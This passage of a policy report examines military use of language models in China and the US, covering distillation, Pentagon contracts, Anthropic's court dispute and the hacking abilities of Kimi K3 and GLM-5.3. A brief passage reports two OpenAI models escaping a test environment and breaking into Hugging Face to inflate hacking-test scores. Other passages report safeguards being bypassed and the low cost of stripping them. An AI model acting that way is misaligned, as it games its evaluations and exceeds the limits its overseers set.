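The American models in the named cases were also old and weak by 2026. InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 date from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model Anthropic released in March 2024. A PLA team starting the code project now could download a much stronger Chinese model and use it directly on classified code, without OpenAI. Cheung points out that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after researchers do it, so the papers show the minimum the PLA can do with closed models and are poor evidence of what it has done with recent ones.

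### The developers' rules and replies

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict training competing systems on their models' outputs. A small code summariser may not compete with anything OpenAI sells, but OpenAI's current policies also prohibit national security and intelligence work without its approval. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to firms controlled by Beijing, and that it monitors use for violations. It also said that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' questions.

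These rules are easier to enforce than Meta's licence was against ChatBIT's makers, because a closed model's developer can block a response or close an account. But the rules did not stop the projects in the review, and outsiders learned about those projects from the researchers' own papers.

### Accusations against Chinese laboratories

The US government's main accusations of distillation concern commercial laboratories. The PLA can download what those laboratories publish, so McFaul and Bresnick describe distillation as another way American technology reaches the PLA.

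Suspicions of training on American models' outputs began with DeepSeek. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly linked to the company extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mahmood attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of copying American models on an "industrial scale". The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander" (Uren 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

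In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 this way and credited its own innovations. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found researchers who thought the accusation lacked evidence. The timing also limits what Moonshot could have gained, because Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to general use only on 9 June, about six weeks before Kratsios spoke. Fable 5's answers could have improved K3 late in its training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on such a large model before 9 June.

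In September, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) repeated the claim about K3 and accused five other companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu). Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies were careless with some details. They list twelve American models as sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but at least eight came out after R1's release in January 2025 and could have contributed only to later versions.

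China's foreign ministry rejected the agencies' claims as unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "technological self-reliance" (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)). Chinese regulators had been more conciliatory at private talks in Chengdu in July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne.

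Good evidence shows that Chinese companies used American models' answers. Anthropic can count suspicious requests, though its attribution of them to particular companies is harder to check. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The models' descriptions of themselves are weaker evidence. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its maker, but a model could pick up such statements from chatbot conversations posted online, without anyone having distilled the model it names.

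How much the practice helped is much less certain. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms and data had also contributed. Mahmood concedes that the effect is hard to estimate, but argues that only copying would explain why Chinese models consistently stay a few months behind. However, the lag has ranged from four to 14 months, and laboratories can also follow a leader by reading its research or hiring its staff. Cheung considers distillation a serious problem but calls its role "not decisive".

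### How much protection closed weights give

An army that holds a model's weights has all of the model's abilities. It can also distil the model without limits, using the probabilities for every possible next token, whereas a closed service usually returns only the chosen text. The agencies' list of Moonshot's sources includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with open weights, which Moonshot could download without an account. Training on a closed model's answers transfers only some of its abilities. Kratsios wrote in April that the copies did not match the originals' full performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

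| | Published weights | Answers from a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| What the army gets | The whole model | Selected abilities in another model |
| Delay | Download and installation | Collecting answers, then training |
| Main costs | Hardware to run the model | Access, training and hardware for the student |
| Can the developer notice? | Not on an isolated network | Sometimes |
| Can the developer intervene? | No | Yes, until the army has the answers it needs |

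The delay is probably the most valuable protection. Chinese models remain roughly four to nine months behind the American frontier even with any help from distillation, and DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind. If an American company published its best model, the PLA could run that model as soon as it had enough hardware. The lag also has other causes, particularly China's shortage of chips, so only part of it comes from relying on distillation. For a narrow tool such as a code summariser, collecting a closed model's answers and training another model on them might take only weeks.

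Money is a much weaker barrier. Claude Sonnet 4.5's output has a list price of $15 per million tokens, so a billion tokens cost $15,000. The agencies also accuse Chinese companies of sharing bulk-bought subscriptions among developers, which would make access even cheaper. Training a large student model costs far more, but a PLA unit that wants one narrow tool can start from a small open-weight model. The finished tool may suit the unit better than a frontier model because it needs much less hardware.

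Developers can see large campaigns but do not always stop them quickly. In September Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges, made between May and July from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to the American radio station WDEZ. If those accounts produced the whole total, they averaged about 43,000 exchanges each. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company disrupted the operations it describes, including one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, the company's most capable. The agencies also advise developers who suspect copying to alter their models' answers subtly, which would make the data less useful.

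Small military projects are harder to catch because they need far less traffic. At its peak, the traffic attributed to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a rate that would produce the Shanghai researchers' 5,000 answers in under three minutes. A PLA team asking for a few thousand code summaries would look much like any group of programmers, and closing its account later would not remove the model it had already trained on the answers.

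For general abilities, the PLA can let Chinese laboratories distill American models and then download the models they publish. Distillation therefore improves the best model the PLA can get without an American release, which reduces what it would gain from one. In the earlier example, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by five points, and publishing Fable 5's weights would have given the PLA about 11 point-months. Suppose that three of K3's points came from distillation, a figure chosen only for illustration. Without them, the lead would have been eight points and the gain about 27 point-months. On these assumptions, distillation had already cut the benefit of keeping Fable 5's weights closed by more than half. Blocking distillation more effectively would restore some of that benefit.

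## American models and armed forces outside China

The United States also uses civilian AI for military work, and its forces use both open-weight and closed models. Meta's licence prohibited any military from using Llama, but on 4 November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that more than a dozen agencies and companies would get the models, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir. Meta also extended the exception to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

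American contractors had always been able to download Llama, so the exception removed only a legal obstacle. A large contractor has good reason to respect a licence, because Meta could sue it in an American court. The PLA has no such reason, so Meta's original ban probably restrained the Pentagon's suppliers more than the PLA's.

Scale AI, which prepares data and builds AI systems for the Pentagon, announced Defense Llama on the same day. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the model as a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for work such as planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. Scale offers it only inside government-controlled environments. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that officials were already using it on classified networks, in both trials and operations. Scale had worked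 on the model over the previous year, so Scale must have started before Meta publicly changed its policy, presumably with Meta's private consent.

These reports make Defense Llama better evidence of an army using Llama than ChatBIT, which may never have been used outside the laboratory. In a more ordinary American use, Lockheed Martin (2024) added Llama to an internal system that writes code and analyses data, and to a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises.

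### A laptop-sized model for soldiers

The best-described military use of OpenAI's gpt-oss models is by EdgeRunner AI, an American contractor. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models, to run without a network. Running offline is useful because an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the link to it in a war, and security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime. At about half a byte per weight, a model of this size takes up a little over 10 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold.

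The company used three language models to build its training data from military documents. The first summarised each document, the second wrote questions and answers about its contents, and the third approved, corrected or discarded each pair. This produced 1.6 million records. FitzGerald and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, at three settings for how long each model reasons before answering.

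| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | No clear difference | No clear difference | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medic | 446 | No clear difference | No clear difference | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

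FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that EdgeRunner's model matched GPT-5 on military tasks, but the small tests cannot establish that. On the cyber questions at medium reasoning, the model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a large difference. The general test is much more reliable, and on it the model made about 5 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium reasoning.

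The company also used its question-writing system to help produce three of the four tests. It removed close matches with the training data, and three US Army officers vetted the questions, but their style may still have favoured the company's own model. The correct answers come from official doctrine, so the tests mostly measure knowledge of manuals and are weak evidence of whether a model can plan an operation. Even so, a small company brought a free model close to a leading closed one on questions that soldiers might ask, without needing OpenAI's help.

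The US Army has since worked with EdgeRunner directly. According to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, the company and the Army's AI centre announced EdgeRunner-Camo in August 2026, an open-weight model trained on Army data for isolated networks. The company says the model cuts errors by up to 37 per cent on six Army tests. The announcement does not name the base model, so it is unclear whether EdgeRunner-Camo is another military use of gpt-oss. It also describes deployment as a future step.

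### Closed models under contract

The Pentagon's largest agreements with frontier laboratories are for closed models. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks (CDAO, 2025). The four ceilings total $800 million, compared with $535.5 million for the priced PLA notices in CSET's two years of data. The comparison is rough, because a ceiling is only the most the Pentagon might spend and the Chinese figure excludes classified work. In its public contracting, the Pentagon makes large deals with the companies that train frontier models, while most PLA notices are small orders for finished systems.

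Closed models have limits on the battlefield. When the Pentagon put a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, in August 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT was a poor fit for combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) adds that neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon wanted to use the platform's models for fighting. EdgeRunner is selling to units that such a service cannot reach. The US military already has contracts for the strongest American models, so an open release adds more in places without a connection than at headquarters.

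The developer's safeguards are another obstacle for the Pentagon. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract and later said it was not the final version. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to it.

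### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's reply

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how far a closed developer can limit what a military customer does with its models. The company had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defense), told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks.

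OpenAI says its agreement rules out unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information and keeps its security-cleared engineers involved. The Intercept interprets the wording as allowing anything the government considers legal. If that is right, OpenAI accepted the main point that Anthropic had refused.

On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" in the Pentagon's systems. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The label also bars contractors from using Claude in military work, a much heavier penalty than losing a contract.

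Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation". The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. But according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the Pentagon could not tell contractors to drop unrelated business with Anthropic. According to Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the government was expected to appeal.

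On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the majority's reasons. Restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for its political views.

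Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless it agrees, the exclusion from Pentagon systems stands, even though Anthropic won in California.

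The dispute is partly about who should set limits in war. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Both arguments have merit. A commander needs to know beforehand what a system will do, but the Pentagon could have got that certainty by choosing another supplier. Barring every military contractor from using Claude in its military work went further than that, although the appeals court thought contractors' use of Claude carried the same risk.

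The Pentagon quickly found replacements for Anthropic. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported on 1 May, less than two months after the removal order, that eight companies had agreed to supply AI for classified networks. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". The actual replacement probably took longer, since an agreement does not put a working system in place.

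### No refusal after publication

Anthropic could bargain because it controlled both the contract and the model, but a developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control of both. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have copied them onto a classified network and used fine-tuning to remove the refusals that the court described. Anthropic could still have objected in public and refused to let its engineers help, but it could not have stopped the Pentagon from using the model.

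The Pentagon and its suppliers see open models as an advantage. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that open models give armed forces real control, while closed ones leave them dependent on the vendor's discretion. According to TechSpot, the inclusion of Nvidia and Reflection AI among the eight companies in the May agreements represents a move towards open models. Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron family. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says that Palantir, a large defence software company, will bring Nemotron to isolated government networks. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, so it gains when customers run their own models.

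Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command, which conducts American military hacking operations, is building systems that can switch between models from any vendor or country, in case its operators want "an open-source made-in-China model". The command is preparing for such a model, but the article doesn't show that it has used one. An open-weight model released in Hangzhou could reach the American military in much the same way that Llama reached the PLA.

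A developer that wants to keep its model out of autonomous weapons loses its best means of doing so when it publishes the weights, because it can no longer refuse access to any army. Refusal has limited value, though. OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon a day after Anthropic refused, so the refusal mainly changed which company was the supplier. Refusal deprives an army of more when the model is well ahead of its rivals, which is also when publication would help the army most.

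### How the American and Chinese channels compare

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Awards of up to $200 million to frontier laboratories, plus work for integrators | Many small awards, mostly to integrators, universities and state firms; little public evidence of contracts with leading laboratories |
| Legal compulsion | The government can bar a supplier's products from military systems and make companies put defence orders first | The intelligence law requires organisations to assist and does not expressly allow refusal |
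| Freedom to decline | Anthropic refused openly, lost its military business and sued | Some companies resist officials quietly, but open refusal would be much riskier |
| Public scrutiny | Courts, journalists and records requests, with many documents redacted | Unclassified notices usually give suppliers and prices, but some are no longer online |

There is a serious argument that the American and Chinese systems are alike. Both armies buy from civilian companies because those companies have the better technology. Both want models that do what officers ask, and both governments can hurt a company that displeases them. American law also lets the government compel companies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make them give priority to defence orders, although it is much less clear that the government could use the act to order a laboratory to retrain a model. After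 the Anthropic case, an American laboratory that depends on government business might well accept terms it dislikes without being ordered to.

The case that the American and Chinese systems differ in kind rests mostly on what happened after Anthropic refused the Pentagon. The company published its objections, sued and won one of two rulings, and the Pentagon had to defend its reasons in court. Remler thinks no Chinese company could refuse the Communist Party. Kania and Laskai found some resistance, but Didi resisted by supplying its data on paper, which it would not have done if it had felt free to refuse.

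The United States has a less clear advantage in public scrutiny. The Intercept had to sue to get OpenAI's contract papers, and the Pentagon blacked out the entire section on custom models in the classified agreement. Most PLA award notices publicly list a price. But outsiders in the United States can challenge secrecy in court, and the press can report the result.

China and the United States buy military AI in broadly similar ways but respond very differently when a company refuses to supply it. That difference matters a great deal for closed models, because the company's consent determines whether the military gets them, but it hardly matters for published weights, which the PLA and the Pentagon can both use without the developer's permission.

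### Do states without a frontier laboratory gain more?

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malicious software called LAMEHUG, which used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The commands collected system information and copied documents. A competent programmer could have scripted them in advance, so Qwen probably added little. The hackers reached the model through Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models and could have cut off their access. They could have avoided that risk by running a downloaded copy.

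A single open release usually helps a country such as Iran no more than it helps China, even though Iran has no laboratory near the frontier and no access to American services. Iran can download Kimi K3 as easily as the PLA can, so both have the same best alternative model. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, both would have gained the same five-point improvement, but Iran's army would have made less use of it because it has fewer engineers and chips.

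The answer can change if the PLA has private access to something better than K3. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had given it a closed model that scored 160, two points above K3. Fable 5 would then have led the PLA's best alternative by three points and Iran's by five. Since the gain grows with the square of the lead, and taking the PLA's absorption as 0.5 again, Iran would gain more than the PLA if its own absorption was above 0.18:

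0.5 × 3² ÷ 5² = 0.18

Countries without a frontier laboratory depend much more than China does on developers continuing to publish their models. If every developer stopped, the PLA could still ask Zhipu for its best model, or Beijing could compel another company to hand one over. A country with no such supplier would be left with the last published models. The frontier is advancing by 14 points a year, so after a year that country would be 14 points further behind, unless it could build a better model or persuade a foreign developer to supply one. America's closest allies can probably buy closed American models, but they could also keep using a published model if the supplier or Washington cut off access.

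The comparison also depends on hardware, because an army's best alternative is the strongest model its machines can run. Few armies under sanctions could easily assemble the 1.4 terabytes of memory that K3 needs, but many could buy laptops that run a model the size of gpt-oss-20b. A small release that adds nothing in a PLA data centre could still be the best model such an army can use in the field.

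## The 2026 Kimi and GLM releases: tests of hacking ability and Beijing's decision to allow them

Hacking probably needs less extra engineering than any other military use of a language model. Armed forces and intelligence services break into networks themselves, their hackers already write code, and a model that can turn a software flaw into a working attack doesn't have to run on a drone. Absorption is therefore likely to be higher for hacking than for most other military work. Privacy also matters more for hacking, because the developer of a closed model could see the target.

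Two Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 made some of this ability available to anyone with enough hardware. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August. Both companies soon published the weights, and Beijing allowed this although it could have stopped them.

### Kimi K3: ahead of earlier open models, well behind American ones

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. One of their two tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June.

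K3 earned all its points for partial progress and never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The best models reached that stage with 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average step is the better guide.

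The Last Ones is easier than most real targets. The testers gave each model a foothold in a network with no active defenders and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. The network's designers had also built in a route for the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once it was inside. An intelligence service would also care about staying hidden, which the test does not measure.

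K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed. In the same month, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months.

### GLM-5.3 and the comparison with Mythos Preview

Zhipu was more cautious with its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Vetted security partners evaluated it during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Zhipu then published the weights under the MIT licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting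 flaws.

GLM-5.3 appeared to be better at finding flaws than at using them, according to Zhipu's own figures. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code. Zhipu put Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model, at 83.8 per cent on the same test. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5.

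CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 better at hacking than any other open-weight model it had evaluated, but about four months behind the American frontier.

Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April and offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described both models as strong at building complete attacks on their own. EconoTimes reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. It also reports that, on a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent.

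A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance, so the ExploitBench result does not establish that Mythos Preview is better than GLM-5.3. The result also fits CAISI's estimate, since GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview. At GLM-5.3's success rate of roughly one in eight, K3 would have completed about five attacks in its 41 attempts. It completed none, which probably reflects a real difference between the two Chinese models, although Anthropic and the government testers may have run ExploitBench differently.

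| Test | Source | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 32%, GLM-5.2 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 0 of 41 | Best models 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step out of 32 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 17, GLM-5.2 11 | Best models 28.5 |
| CyberGym | Zhipu, in Baptista and Chen | GLM-5.3 84.5% | Mythos 5 83.8% |
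| ExploitBench, overall score | Zhipu, in Baptista and Chen | GLM-5.3 54.4% | Mythos 5 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | Anthropic, in EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview 56 of 410 |
| Full control of a program, 100 tasks | Anthropic, in EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 4% | Mythos Preview 6% |

The figures can be compared only within a row. For example, the best models completed almost half of the attacks in the government test, but Mythos Preview completed only 14 per cent in Anthropic's.

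Other testers broadly agree with Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to describe a cheap rival like Zhipu as dangerous. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by Irregular, a security research company, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result yet for an openly available model.

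"At least once" is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds in one try out of ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Criminals who attack thousands of companies can tolerate a low success rate, but a military hacker with one important target often can't, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Irregular also found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a serious fault in an operation that has to stay within narrow limits.

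Matching Mythos Preview may be less alarming than that model's restricted release suggests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, matched it on various hacking tests. But Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower". Either way, similar ability was already for sale in closed models, and GLM-5.3 made it available without a supplier who could monitor users or close their accounts.

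### What withholding GLM-5.3 would have achieved

Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's long initial stage. It also states that hacking ability grew faster than Zhipu expected. The base, which is the expensive part of GLM-5.3, had therefore been public since Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June. A PLA unit with enough chips and good engineers could have begun similar post-training then. Few armies could match Zhipu's work, but GLM-5.3 shows that a published model's score on release day can understate how capable its holders can later make it.

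GLM-5.3 still gave most users something they could not easily have made. On ExploitBench it scored about 22 points more than K3, the best open alternative, while K3 had scored 8 points more than GLM-5.2. Under the working formula, the gain grows with the square of the lead. If the time needed to catch up was proportional to the lead for both models, a hacking group with no other source gained nearly eight times as much from GLM-5.3's release as from K3's. The comparison is rough because Zhipu scored its own model and the government bodies scored the other two.

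The PLA might have obtained GLM-5.3 from Zhipu privately, so the release probably mattered more to foreign governments and criminals than to China's military hackers.

GLM-5.3's weak safeguards matter mainly for less skilled users. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to bypass them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and the same methods all failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China estimated that removing the safeguards from the published weights would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. That cost would deter some amateurs but not an army, so stronger refusals would have done little to prevent military use of the model.

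### Defenders and criminals

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would raise their scores on a hacking test. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help investigate and contain the breach after several leading hosted models had struggled. A likely reason is that investigators have to show a model the attacker's code and commands, and safeguards designed to refuse attackers can also refuse investigators. An open-weight model also lets the victim keep the evidence on its own machines.

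The case is good evidence that an open model can help defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the strongest possible model, because GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier and was still good enough. A closed developer could also have helped by giving verified investigators a version of its model with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic had tried something similar on a larger scale with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. But Glasswing's members had about four months to find flaws before a comparable open-weight model appeared, while Zhipu's vetted partners had two weeks. After a flaw is found, someone also has to write a repair, and every hospital and ministry that uses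 the software has to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one machine without the repair.

The two House committees treat the breaches at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek-powered tool, as an early warning. The tool is an open-source program that tests networks for weaknesses, and its makers presumably built it for defenders, who routinely attack their own networks. The case supports the view that criminals will use such tools. It does not show that DeepSeek's publication of its model made the breaches possible, because the public reports the committees rely on do not establish whether the attacker could have done the same with another model or with ordinary hacking software.

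Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was less worried about GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises his argument that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release, and that this weakens the case for banning open models. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about spying, because spies would run the model on their own machines and try to hide from victims which tool they had used. Five weeks is also a short time for an intrusion to be carried out, discovered and traced.

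### Why Beijing let the releases go ahead

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, starts from the premise that the Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights, by law or other means. He infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They could also see large benefits, because open models had shown that China was closer to the United States than most people thought, had put Chinese technology into products around the world, and had undercut expensive American services.

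Another reason to allow publication is that it eases the shortage of chips. Scientific American reported that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that open weights give China's chipmakers a model to design for.

Webster doubts that the Communist Party will close the models because dissidents might use them, as some observers expect. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and to reach a large audience, so the state could probably trace an organised campaign, and the hardware to run the strongest models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. He considers a threat to Chinese networks a much more plausible reason to close the models, but in mid-August he thought this threat had evidently not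 been enough yet. He cited the joint British and American finding that Chinese models were well behind in hacking. GLM-5.3 then narrowed that gap, but its weights still came out less than two weeks after his article.

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July did not settle China's policy on open weights. Xi urged countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some commentators took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster points out that the wording dates from China's 2017 AI plan, which predates modern language models. Xi went on to call for security and "controllability", and closed by warning about loss of control.

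Officials were already discussing limits when Xi spoke. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The options went as far as barring public release. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the talks also covered the companies' unreleased models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) described a wider consultation that included training data and chip designs.

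On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies could still sell foreigners access to a model through a website or app, but sending a model containing restricted technology abroad for someone else to run would count as an export. EconoTimes reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) quotes the ministry's explanation that such tools could be used to attack infrastructure and get past national security defences.

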